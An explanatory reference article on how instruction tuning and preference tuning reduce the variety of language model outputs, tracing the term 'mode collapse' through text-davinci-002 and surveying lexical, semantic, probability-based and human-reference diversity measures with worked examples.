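# Loss of output diversity in instruction-tuned and preference-tuned language models, and how it is measured

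## What diversity collapse is and how it was noticed

Diversity collapse is a large fall in the variety of a language model's outputs after its developers train it to follow instructions or to satisfy human raters. Many authors call it mode collapse. Researchers usually compare the tuned model with its base model, the same network after pretraining on a large body of text but before this tuning. They have reported the fall in stories, summaries, mathematics and answers to contested questions, but they disagree about its size and which part of training causes it.

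Fortier, Chen and West (2026) give a small example in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*. They prompted the base model Llama 3.1 8B with only the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is" and sampled 100 continuations, which compared time to many different things, from a rubber band to a worm. They also fine-tuned the model on just under a thousand example answers, one of which called time a sandwich. Of 100 metaphors from the tuned version, 48 called time a river, and the sandwich comparison did not become common.

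Fortier and colleagues then returned to the base model and put the words "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the opening. This time, 87 of the 100 metaphors were rivers. They conclude that the model learns its stock answers in pretraining and that tuning mostly brings them out. This conclusion may not generalize far, because they tested five topics and fine-tuned one model, and the greeting is itself a strong cue about what sort of text should follow. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that tuning causes whatever appears after it.

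### A model as a distribution over answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer y to a prompt x. It builds that probability up one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

To produce an answer, software draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. Two answers to the same prompt are therefore two samples from the same distribution. Pretraining pushes that distribution towards the frequencies in the training text. If people finish a sentence in forty different ways, the loss is lowest when the model gives each ending a probability proportional to how often it appears.

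Users can adjust a model's output distribution slightly during sampling, mainly through temperature, a number that divides the model's raw token scores (logits) before they are converted to probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, lower values favour the likeliest tokens, and higher values make the probabilities more even. Raising the temperature may not fix repetitive answers after tuning, because the alternatives may have too little probability left. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a gap of more than 14 between the two highest logits, which gives the top token odds of over a million to one at temperature 1. At 2, the highest setting the API accepts, the odds are still about 1,100 to one, and a roughly even draw would need a temperature near 17.

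### The stages of post-training

Post-training is everything developers do to a base model to turn it into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of example answers to example instructions. SFT uses the same next-token loss as pretraining and differs only in the data.

Preference tuning comes next. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it has two parts, which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) set out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. People compared pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post and picked the better one. The researchers then trained a reward model r to give the preferred summary the higher score, by minimising

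−log σ(r(x, y_preferred) − r(x, y_rejected)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference in scores into a probability that the first summary wins. Finally they trained the summarising model, π, by reinforcement learning to maximise

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

Here π_ref is the reference model, the supervised model that this stage started from. The second term is the KL penalty, which lowers an answer's reward if the tuned model makes it much more probable than the reference model did, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues included the penalty to keep the model near the kind of text that the reward model has seen, and to encourage randomness in the model, "deterring it from collapsing to a single mode". So OpenAI's researchers had identified the risk of collapse and added a safeguard against it two years before users began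 to complain.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the same kind of paired judgements, without a separate reward model. It increases the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced as a final stage, a program checks each answer and training maximises the proportion that are correct.

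Tülu 3 is trained with SFT, then preference tuning, then RLVR. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that Tülu 3 used about a million preference pairs and about 10,000 RLVR prompts. Leading commercial models go through many more rounds, and their makers do not publish the details. Recipes also differ in ways that matter for diversity. For example, the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3, another open family, has no KL penalty, as Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) describe in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. Finding out which stage narrows a model's output therefore depends heavily on the few developers who release a checkpoint after each stage.

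### What people mean by lost diversity

Per-prompt diversity is how much repeated answers to one prompt differ, as in the 100 metaphors about time. Across-prompt diversity is how much answers to different prompts differ. A chatbot that gave each question its own fixed reply would have no per-prompt diversity but plenty across prompts. In an early controlled experiment, Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF lowered both.

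A third kind of homogeneity is the similarity between models from different companies. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which compares 25 models in detail, calls this inter-model homogeneity. Patel and colleagues, cited in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), report that the distance between models' outputs shrank from 2023 to 2026. This similarity is logically independent of the other two kinds. Ten models could each give the same wide range of answers, or each could repeat a single answer that differs from the other nine. In the metaphor experiment, shared tuning cannot explain why base models from two developers, Olmo 3 and Qwen3, both settled on "time is a thief" once the assistant's greeting was in their context.

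How varied a model's outputs are also depends on what one counts. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) distinguishes lexical diversity (variety of words and phrases), semantic diversity (variety of meaning) and logical diversity (variety of propositions or opinions). Researchers usually estimate semantic diversity with embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. They measure logical diversity with a classifier that judges whether one text implies or contradicts another.

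Lexical and semantic diversity can move in opposite directions. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt from Olmo 3 models. Averaged over 15 tasks, the number of effectively different meanings among the 16 fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 after full post-training. On story prompts, the version of Olmo 3 that reasons before answering told more similar stories than the base model but in more varied wording. Semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20 while lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Some of the lexical gain may come from the base model repeating itself, as base models tend to do, especially at fairly low temperatures like the 0.6 used here. The classifier still found that the reasoning version's stories contradicted each other more than they agreed. It found the same for that version's answers to contested questions, and Karouzos and colleagues could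 not tell whether this reflected a range of viewpoints or incoherence.

Losing different kinds of variety harms different users. Doshi and Hauser, cited in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), found that AI help raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike, a problem that appears only when many writers use the same tool. Social scientists who use a model in place of survey respondents need answers in realistic proportions, but instruction-tuned models can describe a distribution correctly and still fail to sample from it. Companies that generate synthetic training data from a model with little variety pass that limitation on to the next model. Methods that draw many answers and keep the best or most frequent gain little when the answers repeat. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on Gwern Branwen's website, suggests that the problem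 persists because tuning improves the default answer, which everyone sees, while the loss is visible only across a large collection of outputs.

### Mode collapse and model collapse

The term "mode collapse" comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an earlier kind of image generator. In training, a generator competes against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. The generator can do well by repeatedly producing a few convincing images, and so miss most of the modes, or peaks, of the distribution of real images.

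A GAN should reproduce the variety of its training data, so the standard for its diversity is clear. The standard for a tuned language model is much less clear, because much of a base model's variety on an arithmetic problem consists of wrong answers, which tuning should remove. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* handles this by defining a model as collapsed if its outputs are, on average, more similar to each other than samples from a target distribution are. By that standard, some models are too diverse. Most studies instead compare tuned models with the base model, which is convenient but counts the removal of errors as a loss.

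Model collapse is a separate problem from diversity collapse. It happens when developers train successive models on text generated by earlier ones. Each generation loses more of the rare cases in the original distribution. This can happen without preference tuning.

The two can reinforce each other. If a large share of recent web text comes from tuned chatbots, a new base model will learn the chatbots' habits before anyone tunes it. *Generative AI mode collapse* makes this claim about the spread of ChatGPT's output. If true, this could explain some of the river and thief examples above. Fortier and colleagues raise a related possibility for Qwen3, which needed less prompting than the other base models to converge, but they did not examine any pretraining data.

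### The puzzle of text-davinci-002

The term "mode collapse" entered discussion of language models through *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a blog post published in November 2022 by a researcher who writes as janus and was then at the AI safety company Conjecture. The post described odd behavior in text-davinci-002, a model that OpenAI offered through its API. When asked "are bugs real?", the model replied almost every time that there was no one answer and it was up to the individual to decide. It often put more than 99% probability on each successive token. The older model davinci gave varied replies to the same question.

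janus first suspected that the model had overfitted to examples of tactful answers to controversial questions. Other cases fitted that badly. One prompt began a story, in the style of the message board 4chan, about a lawyer whom Google's chatbot LaMDA had hired, and in sample after sample the narrator simply left. It is hard to imagine many such stories in OpenAI's tuning data. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, whereas text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Small changes to the prompt usually left the favourite in place. An entirely different prompt often produced a new one, which took anywhere from about 10% to 70% of the probability.

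Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference to the answer about bugs, and at 1.9 the text soon became nonsense. When janus edited the answer partway through and let the model continue, the model usually incorporated the edit and then returned to nearly the same ending. janus called such endings attractors, and found none like them in the base model.

The post also collected older cases in which developers had over-trained models with reinforcement learning. One model from Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project wrote all its summaries to a single template, which included the misspelling "postponees". Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, told janus about a model that its developers had accidentally over-trained to produce positive sentiment. Its stories ended up at a wedding party however they began. This model's outputs collapsed across prompts, whereas text-davinci-002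 mostly had a different attractor for each kind of prompt.

Whether text-davinci-002 collapsed also depended on the prompt format. Question-and-answer formats were the most likely to trigger collapse, while a prompt that looked like a Python interpreter session produced fairly evenly distributed random numbers. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) starts from a similar observation, that current models do not always produce stock text.

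The original title of *Mysteries of mode collapse* ended with the words "due to RLHF". janus withdrew those words on 19 November, in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, after learning that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. OpenAI soon reported in its index of models that it had trained the model with a method it called FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model outputs that its labellers had rated 7 out of 7. OpenAI did use RLHF on the model's successor, text-davinci-003.

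The best-known example of collapse from preference tuning therefore appeared to be an example of collapse from SFT. However, Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the highly rated outputs used for fine-tuning came from a mix of previously trained models, with few if any from base models. If some of those models had been through RLHF, the fine-tuning might only have copied a narrowness that RLHF had created, but nobody outside the company could check whether they had.

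A follow-up from Conjecture in March 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, tried some of the same prompts on text-davinci-003 and found that the fixation on 97 was gone. On another prompt, the base model had the lowest entropy, meaning its probabilities were the most concentrated. The post suggested the KL penalty as a possible reason, since RLHF has one and ordinary fine-tuning usually does not. It relied on a handful of prompts, and commenters pointed out that davinci was the wrong baseline because both tuned models descended from code-davinci-002.

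One commenter was unconvinced for a different reason, arguing that the measurement was probably at fault because anyone who had asked text-davinci-003 for more than a few poems could see how alike they were. A model that ends every story with a wedding may still have many options for each next word, so its token-by-token entropy could look normal. The commenter proposed comparing embeddings of whole answers instead. The post's author had already tried that with OpenAI's embedding model, but had given up when it placed plainly similar completions far apart.

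## Measures computed from sampled text

Researchers now usually measure diversity collapse by comparing whole answers. This requires only a model's text, not its probabilities, so they can apply it to commercial chatbots as well as open models. But about a dozen measures are in common use, and sometimes one shows that tuning raised diversity while another shows that it lowered it.

### Sampling and scoring

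The procedure starts with a list of N prompts. The researcher draws K answers to each prompt, gives each set of K answers a diversity score D, and averages the scores. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared SFT and RLHF models in this way, with 500 prompts, 16 answers to each and a temperature of 1. If O₁ is the set of answers to the first prompt, O₂ the set for the next, and so on, then

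per-prompt diversity = [D(O₁) + D(O₂) + … + D(O_N)] / N.

For across-prompt diversity they kept only the first answer to each prompt and scored those 500 answers as one set:

across-prompt diversity = D({y₁, y₂, …, y_N}), where yᵢ is the first answer in Oᵢ.

Across-prompt diversity depends partly on how varied the prompts are, because different questions call for different answers. Comparing two models on this measure is therefore of little use unless both answered the same prompts.

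Some choices of D pool all the text in a set and count repetitions, while others compare the answers two at a time. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, turn any score for the similarity of two texts into a diversity measure by averaging it over all K(K − 1)/2 pairs in a set of K answers and negating the result. A set of 16 answers has 120 pairs, but a set of 500 has 124,750, which makes the slower similarity scores impractical for large collections.

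### Counting words and phrases

Distinct-n is the simplest measure. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and

distinct-n = number of different n-grams in the set / total number of n-grams in the set.

Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of texts divided by the total number of n-grams, and many researchers average it over n from 1 to 5. The ratio tends to fall as texts get longer, because words such as "the" keep recurring while new words become rarer. It also doesn't separate repetition within an answer from repetition across answers. If a base model gets stuck repeating one sentence within each of 16 answers, distinct-n will be low even if the answers have nothing in common with each other.

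*Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) proposes a correction for length, expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD). It divides the number of different tokens, U, by the number one would expect after drawing C tokens at random from a vocabulary of V equally likely ones:

EAD = U / (V · [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C]).

On several dialogue datasets, distinct fell roughly linearly as the samples got longer, while EAD stayed level. EAD can exceed 1 because a text may contain a larger number of different tokens than expected from random drawing.

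The correction grows with the number of tokens in the set. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, sixteen answers of 200 tokens each contain 3,200 tokens. Drawing that many at random would give about 3,035 different tokens, so EAD is only 5% higher than distinct-1. For 500 answers of the same length, EAD is about three and a half times distinct-1. The correction therefore matters much more for across-prompt comparisons than for per-prompt ones, at least for single tokens.

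Self-BLEU borrows a score from machine translation. BLEU compares a candidate text with one or more reference texts:

BLEU = b · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4),

where pₙ is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the references, and b lowers the score of a candidate that is too short. To get self-BLEU, researchers treat each answer as the candidate and the other answers as references, and average the results. A high value means low diversity. Some implementations compare each answer with all the others at once and some go pair by pair, which can give very different numbers.

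The compression ratio relies on the fact that repetitive text takes up less space when compressed. Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, join all the texts into one file, compress it with the common program gzip, and compute

compression ratio = size of the original file / size of the compressed file.

A higher gzip compression ratio means more repetition. Computing the ratio after replacing every word with its part of speech (noun, verb and so on) also detects sentences that share a grammatical pattern but no words. Gzip matches repeated strings only within the preceding 32 kilobytes, so the order of the texts can affect the result in a large collection.

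Shaib and colleagues also use a self-repetition score. For each text, they count how many other texts contain each of its four-word sequences, add up the counts, and take the logarithm of one plus the total. They then average the results over the collection to measure how much the texts reuse stock phrases.

### Comparing meanings

Mean pairwise embedding distance is the most common measure of semantic diversity. If e(y) is the embedding of answer y, then

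D = 1 − average over all pairs of cos(e(yᵢ), e(yⱼ)),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Kirk and colleagues used Sentence-BERT, a model trained to place sentences of similar meaning close together. The average hides how the answers are arranged, since two tight clusters can give the same figure as an even spread. It also inherits whatever the embedding model treats as similar. An embedding that mainly reflects topic, for example, would place two stories about lighthouse keepers close together even if their plots differ.

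NLI diversity measures logical diversity with a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, the kind that looks for implications and contradictions. In its simplest form,

D = (contradicting pairs − implying pairs) / all pairs.

Such classifiers mostly learn from short sentences, so Kirk and colleagues gave theirs single sentences sampled from the answers. The measure suits answers to a contested question better than it suits fiction, because two unrelated stories usually neither imply nor contradict each other and so add nothing to the score. A model whose answers contradict each other because of errors will also score well.

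Another approach sorts equivalent answers into groups and counts the groups. This is easiest for computer programs. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) runs all the programs on the same inputs and treats two as equivalent if every output matches. For prose, a trained classifier or a language model has to judge whether answers are equivalent. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) reports that the classifier used in NoveltyBench, a benchmark of open-ended prompts, is 79% accurate. If its errors were spread evenly, it would misjudge about nine of the 45 pairs among ten answers.

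Group counts are also easy to combine with a test of quality, which gives a form of quality-filtered diversity. Shypula and colleagues compute

D = number of different meanings among the valid answers / K.

They use a pairwise version for their main results because the simple count is misleading when the number of valid answers varies. As written, the pairwise formula for programs counts a valid program paired with an invalid one as a difference. Two identical working programs and two broken ones therefore score 4/6, the same as two working programs of one kind and two of another. For prose, they avoid this problem by multiplying the distance between two texts by a quality score for each. Karouzos and colleagues instead measure embedding distance twice, once over all K answers and once over only the correct ones, and treat the difference as variety caused by errors. The comparison works only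 for prompts with at least two correct answers.

The Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, introduced, turns similarities into an effective number of different answers. The researcher puts the similarities in a K × K table, with 1 for each answer's similarity to itself, and divides every entry by K. The eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_K of this table sum to 1, and

Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

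Each eigenvalue is the weight of one independent direction in which the answers vary. The Vendi Score ranges from 1, when all K answers are identical (one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0), to K, when they are completely dissimilar (every eigenvalue is 1/K). It requires no human text for comparison, and it can be lexical or semantic because the user can choose any suitable similarity function. Two Vendi Scores are comparable only if they use the same function.

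*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalises the formula to a family with an adjustable order q:

VS_q = (Σ λᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q)).

The original score is the limit as the order q approaches 1. Low orders give more weight to rare items, and high orders are more sensitive to duplicates. The paper recommends an order between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity and infinite order for detecting memorised or duplicated items. Studies of diversity collapse mostly report the original score.

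### A worked example

Suppose a model gives four answers, "a cat", "a cat", "a dog" and "a dog". They contain eight words, three of them different, so distinct-1 is 3/8. EAD instead divides by the number of different words expected in eight random draws from the vocabulary. It is almost the same here, because draws from a large vocabulary would hardly ever repeat.

The replies are identical in two of the six pairs and have a distance of 0.5 in the other four, so the mean pairwise distance is (4 × 0.5)/6, or 0.33. The replies form two groups. If they answer the question of what animal is in a picture, the replies contradict each other in the four mixed pairs and imply each other in the two identical pairs, so the NLI diversity is (4 − 2)/6, also 0.33.

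For the Vendi Score, the table of similarities divided by four is

0.25  0.25  0.125  0.125
0.25  0.25  0.125  0.125
0.125  0.125  0.25  0.25
0.125  0.125  0.25  0.25

Its eigenvalues are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0. The first corresponds to what all four answers share, and the second to the contrast between cats and dogs. The score is exp(0.75 × 0.288 + 0.25 × 1.386), or 1.75, which is a little less than two because cats and dogs are somewhat alike. The score would be 1.97 at order 0.1 and 1.33 at infinite order.

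Two-word answers contain no three- or four-word sequences, so Self-BLEU has to be computed here from single words and word pairs only. The score is 1 if each answer is compared with all the others at once, because each has an exact copy in the set, and 0.33 if it is averaged over pairs of answers.

The next example replaces the animals with four replies to the question of what someone missed in the first 20 minutes: "Not much", "It was pretty dull", "Not anything that important" and "Very little, it was uneventful". In Tevet and Berant's data, a crowdworker wrote these replies as paraphrases of a single idea. The table below assumes that the embedding model gives every pair of paraphrases a similarity of 0.9 in one column and 0.6 in the other.

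| Measure | Two cats, two dogs | Paraphrases, similarity 0.9 | Paraphrases, similarity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 (higher = more diverse) | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Self-BLEU, pair by pair (lower = more diverse) | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| NLI diversity, with a perfect classifier | 0.33 | −1 | −1 |
| Number of groups | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Vendi Score | 1.75 | 1.42 | 2.56 |

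Distinct-1 and self-BLEU rank the paraphrases as far more diverse than the animals. The compression ratio would misrank longer texts in the same way, because reworded sentences contain few repeated strings. The embedding measures rank the two sets correctly only if the embedding model gives the paraphrases similar embeddings. At a similarity of 0.6, the Vendi Score is more than 2.5 effective answers, even though the paraphrases all express the same answer.

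### Comparing with human text

The measures so far describe a model's answers without saying how varied they ought to be. Another group compares them with texts that people wrote for the same task. Precision and recall do this in an embedding space. Around each human text, the researcher draws a sphere that reaches its k-th nearest human neighbour, and the spheres together make up the human region. A model region is built in the same way from the model's texts. Then

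precision = share of model texts inside the human region,
recall = share of human texts inside the model region.

High precision suggests realistic text, and high recall suggests that the model covers the range of human writing. However, a few strange outputs can raise recall misleadingly. An isolated text has distant neighbours and therefore a large sphere, which can cover human texts unlike anything the model wrote.

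MAUVE sorts human and model embeddings into clusters and compares the two histograms, P for people and Q for the model. For each weight w between 0 and 1 it forms the mixture R = wP + (1 − w)Q and computes the point

(exp(−c · KL(Q‖R)), exp(−c · KL(P‖R))),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and c is a constant. MAUVE is the area under the curve that these points trace, and identical histograms give 1. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, point out that a low value could reflect either repetitive text or bad text, and that MAUVE cannot separate them. Like precision and recall, it also needs large samples and a suitable human reference.

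Human-written reference text is getting harder to find as chatbot text spreads online. Peeperkorn and colleagues used 53 story prompts from Reddit, each with 50 human stories, all collected before language models were in wide use. Base models scored high on MAUVE against these stories, but Peeperkorn and colleagues acknowledge that the stories could easily have been in the models' training data. If so, part of the base models' apparent advantage may come from having learned these particular stories.

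### Testing the measures against known diversity

Tevet and Berant tested the measures on sets of texts whose diversity they had controlled. The tasks were ending a four-sentence story, replying to a Reddit comment, and continuing a three-word opening. In the temperature test, they used a language model to generate sets of ten answers at 100 temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2, then checked how well each measure's ranking of the sets matched the ranking by temperature.

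In the content test, each crowdworker wrote five answers that were as different as possible, then chose one and rephrased it five times. A good measure should separate the varied sets from the paraphrases. Other workers rated the diversity of the same sets from 1 to 5 as a human benchmark.

| Measure | Temperature test, correlation (stories / replies / openings) | Content test, best accuracy (stories / replies / openings) |
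|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.76 / 0.89 / 0.91 | 77% / 67% / 68% |
| BERTScore (compares word embeddings) | 0.69 / 0.87 / 0.88 | 77% / 74% / 69% |
| Sentence-BERT distance | 0.65 / 0.80 / 0.74 | 90% / 79% / 81% |
| Human ratings | 0.69 / 0.81 / 0.79 | 95% / 81% / 89% |

Distinct-n did best on temperature and poorly on content, where guessing would score about 50%. Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes an answer's wording and has less effect on its content. Their examples suggest that some of the variety at high temperatures comes from errors. At a temperature of 0.25, the model ended four of five versions of a story about a fire next door with "It was a fire". At 1.1, one version ended with the fire turning out to be a mechanic.

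Human ratings are an imperfect standard too. In pilot studies, raters gave low diversity ratings to varied sets of answers if the answers were poor, so Tevet and Berant had raters score quality separately and then told them to ignore it when rating diversity. Raters struggled with sets of more than ten answers. When asked to rate only variety of form, they still gave higher ratings to sets with more varied content.

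Later studies sometimes overstate what this work showed. Kirk and colleagues write that Tevet and Berant found all three measures used in Kirk's study (distinct n-grams, Sentence-BERT distance and NLI diversity) to align well with human judgement. But Tevet and Berant did not test the NLI measure, and distinct n-grams did poorly in their test of content diversity. Sentence-BERT has the best support of the three, but the content test used short texts written by people, mostly one sentence long, whereas studies of collapse apply the measure to whole stories written by chatbots.

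In 2026, Khoriaty and colleagues tested a new measure on McDiv, the enlarged version of this dataset. They give the answers one after another to a separate base model and record how surprising the last one is, in bits per byte, given the others in its context. If the answers are alike, the earlier ones make the last one easy to predict. They multiply this figure by a coherence term, which is low when the answers are implausible on their own, so that random text does not count as diverse. On the openings task, where it did best, the measure separated the sets with 84.6% accuracy, compared with 89.7% for Sentence-BERT, an embedding method from 2019.

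Khoriaty and colleagues also found a flaw in the dataset. Workers tended to choose a specific, dramatic ending to paraphrase, so the low-diversity sets contain unusually surprising text. This distorts any measure based on surprise, though it should affect embedding-based measures less. They also doubt that temperature is a useful label for diversity of meaning, which weakens the case for measures that do well only on the temperature test.

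Programs allow a different kind of check, because running them shows whether they behave differently. Shypula and colleagues asked models for programs that could do anything sensible with a given input format. They compared the number of distinct working behaviours with distances from CodeBERTScore, an embedding-based measure for code. Preference-tuned models scored 1.86 standard deviations lower than SFT models on the embedding measure, but 0.77 higher on the count of working behaviours. Among valid programs alone, preference-tuned models scored lower on both measures. The disagreement therefore came mostly from whether broken programs were counted, rather than from the embedding measure misjudging how varied the programs were.

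### Length, and measures that repeat each other

Shaib and colleagues tested lexical measures on news summaries by six instruction-tuned models, using 500 articles from each of two datasets. Length had a large effect on the scores. The full articles, at about 450 words each, had a compression ratio of 2.62, while GPT-4's summaries, at about 55 words, had a ratio of 2.36. Without accounting for length, these ratios would suggest that the summaries were more diverse than the articles. Measures of the distinct-n type correlated strongly with length, pairwise measures moderately, and self-BLEU only weakly.

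Cutting all the texts to the same length changed the ranking of the models. StableLM had the longest summaries of the CNN/Daily Mail articles and the highest compression ratio, but after truncation Llama-2 was clearly the most repetitive. But truncation discards repetition near the end of a text and has to be redone whenever a new model produces shorter answers. Shaib and colleagues recommend always reporting length and not comparing scores when lengths differ.

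Some comparisons avoid the length problem because the texts happen to be about equally long. On the XSum dataset, Flan-T5's summaries and the human ones both averaged about 21 words, and the compression ratio was 2.67 for Flan-T5 and 2.28 for the humans. In a study of people writing with AI help, texts averaged between 370 and 375 words in every condition. The ratio was 2.90 for people writing alone, 2.94 with GPT-3 and 3.06 with its instruction-tuned version, and the order was the same on the other scores. These are better evidence of lost lexical variety than any comparison between models that typically produce texts of different lengths.

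Many of the lexical measures carried nearly the same information. The compression ratio correlated moderately to strongly with most of the others, so a study that reports distinct-n, EAD and a compression ratio has something closer to one finding than three. The compression ratio is also far faster to compute. Pairwise scores for about 50,000 instructions would have taken between 48 and 800 hours. Shaib and colleagues suggest reporting the compression ratio for words and for parts of speech, together with self-repetition and self-BLEU.

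Shaib and colleagues advise against an average based on BERTScore because it hardly differed between human and model texts. That reasoning is somewhat circular for the study of diversity collapse. They assumed that human text is more diverse, without collecting human judgements of diversity, and preferred measures that showed this difference. A measure chosen in this way will tend to show that models lack variety. A better reason to avoid BERTScore is that it did worse than Sentence-BERT in Tevet and Berant's content test.

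### Other choices that affect the result

The number of answers, K, affects some measures more than others. If the four answers about cats and dogs became eight in the same proportions, distinct-1 would halve to 0.19 and the number of groups per answer would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, although the model had not changed. The Vendi Score would stay at 1.75, but it rises with K if every new answer is a little different. When all pairs have a similarity of 0.5, the Vendi Score is 2.9 for four answers, 7.1 for 16 and 13.5 for 50. It is therefore risky to compare the effective numbers from Karouzos and colleagues, who used 16 answers, with those from Peeperkorn and colleagues, who used 50. Mean pairwise distance is safer for comparing studies with different K, since its expected value does not depend on K when the answers are independent samples.

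Temperature is harder to set fairly. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every Olmo 3 model at 0.6, although its developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. Using the same temperature keeps the comparison controlled, but a lower temperature removes more variety from a model that spreads its probability widely than from one that already puts nearly all of it on a single token. The loss from tuning therefore probably looks smaller at 0.6 than it would at 1.0. Developers could equally argue for testing each model at its recommended setting, which would instead measure the variety users will get.

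Distances also depend on the embedding model. Kirk and colleagues, Karouzos and colleagues, and Peeperkorn and colleagues used different embedding models, so a distance of 0.2 in one study may not be equivalent to 0.2 in another. An embedding model that misses similarities, like the one Conjecture tried, could badly distort a result, as the worked example shows. Percentage changes within one study are more informative than absolute values, but they still depend on how the embedding model spaces out similar texts.

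Prompt format can change the measured diversity of the same model. Instruction-tuned models normally receive their input in a chat template, a fixed layout with special markers for the user's and the assistant's turns. Peeperkorn and colleagues gave tuned models the same story prompts in this template and as plain text to continue. The template lowered diversity in almost every comparison. Even without it, the tuned models were significantly less diverse than the base models. The format therefore accounts for part of the diversity lost between base model and chatbot, although tuning teaches the model how to respond to the format.

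Given only a story prompt, a base model may produce a list, repeat itself or write something else that is not a story, and an embedding measure will count some of this as diversity. To keep base models on task, Peeperkorn and colleagues added the first 20 tokens of a human story to the prompt and had the model continue from there. They used a different opening for each of the 50 samples and gave the same openings to the tuned models. This kept the base models on task, but the different openings add variety to the output of both kinds of model, which could hide part of a tuned model's tendency to start every story in the same way.

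Shypula and colleagues tried prompts with no examples, two worked examples, and two examples plus written reasoning. Examples show a base model what kind of answer is wanted, but they can also make its answers resemble them. Kirk and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the RLHF model with the SFT model it started from, since both can follow instructions. That comparison isolates the effect of RLHF better, but it doesn't measure any diversity already lost during SFT.

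## Measures computed from the model's own probabilities

Even fifty sampled answers give only a rough picture of the distribution they come from. Researchers who can run a model themselves can read the probability of every possible next token and measure how concentrated those probabilities are.

### Token entropy and sequence entropy

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. If p(v) is the probability of token v at some point in an answer, then

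token entropy = −Σ p(v) log p(v).

Entropy is zero if one token is certain and log m if m tokens are equally likely. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, and raising e to the entropy gives an effective number of choices. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33 nats, or about 1.4 effective choices.

Sequence entropy applies the same formula to whole answers. A model can write too many answers to list, but researchers can estimate sequence entropy by sampling some answers, adding up the token entropies along each, and averaging the totals. This works because sequence entropy equals the average of these totals over all the answers the model could write, weighted by their probability.

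Neither token entropy nor sequence entropy measures how many different ideas a model produces. Suppose one model chooses among 50 equally likely plots with its first word, then writes the rest of each 100-token story without variation. Its average token entropy is only 0.04 nats, or 1.04 choices per token. A second model always tells the same story but chooses between two equally likely synonyms at each of 100 positions. Its average token entropy is 0.69 nats, and it can produce 2¹⁰⁰ texts, all with the same plot. Both measures rank the second model as far more diverse.

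In real models, token-level and output-level diversity do not always rise and fall together, so O'Mahony and colleagues treat them separately when they compare training stages. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) and *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) both measure average token entropy and the entropy of the final answers on mathematics problems, with *The Invisible Leash* using 32 attempts. For one model after RLVR, the entropy of the final answers was about three times as high on one benchmark as on another (4.88 against 1.64), but the token entropy was lower (0.065 against 0.087). In a long solution, the final number may depend on a few uncertain tokens, which barely affect an average over thousands of tokens.

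*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) finds that more than 86% of the 20% of token positions with the highest entropy are the same before and after RLVR. Training mostly changed the entropy at positions where the base model was already uncertain, and tended to raise it there. Answer diversity can therefore fall after RLVR without entropy falling at every uncertain position.

Entropy over final answers is easier to interpret. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) sampled 256 answers per question from two small Qwen2.5 models and found that this entropy fell after RLVR at every level of difficulty, even on questions the base model almost never got right. Removing wrong answers can't explain the fall on these hard questions, because the trained models often settled on a wrong answer.

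For open-ended text, researchers can compute semantic entropy by grouping answers that have the same meaning and taking the entropy of the group frequencies. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) reports that the correlation between semantic entropy and other diversity measures varied across datasets, and interprets this as a sign that semantic entropy captures meaning rather than wording. That may be right, but a noisy measure would also correlate poorly with the others.

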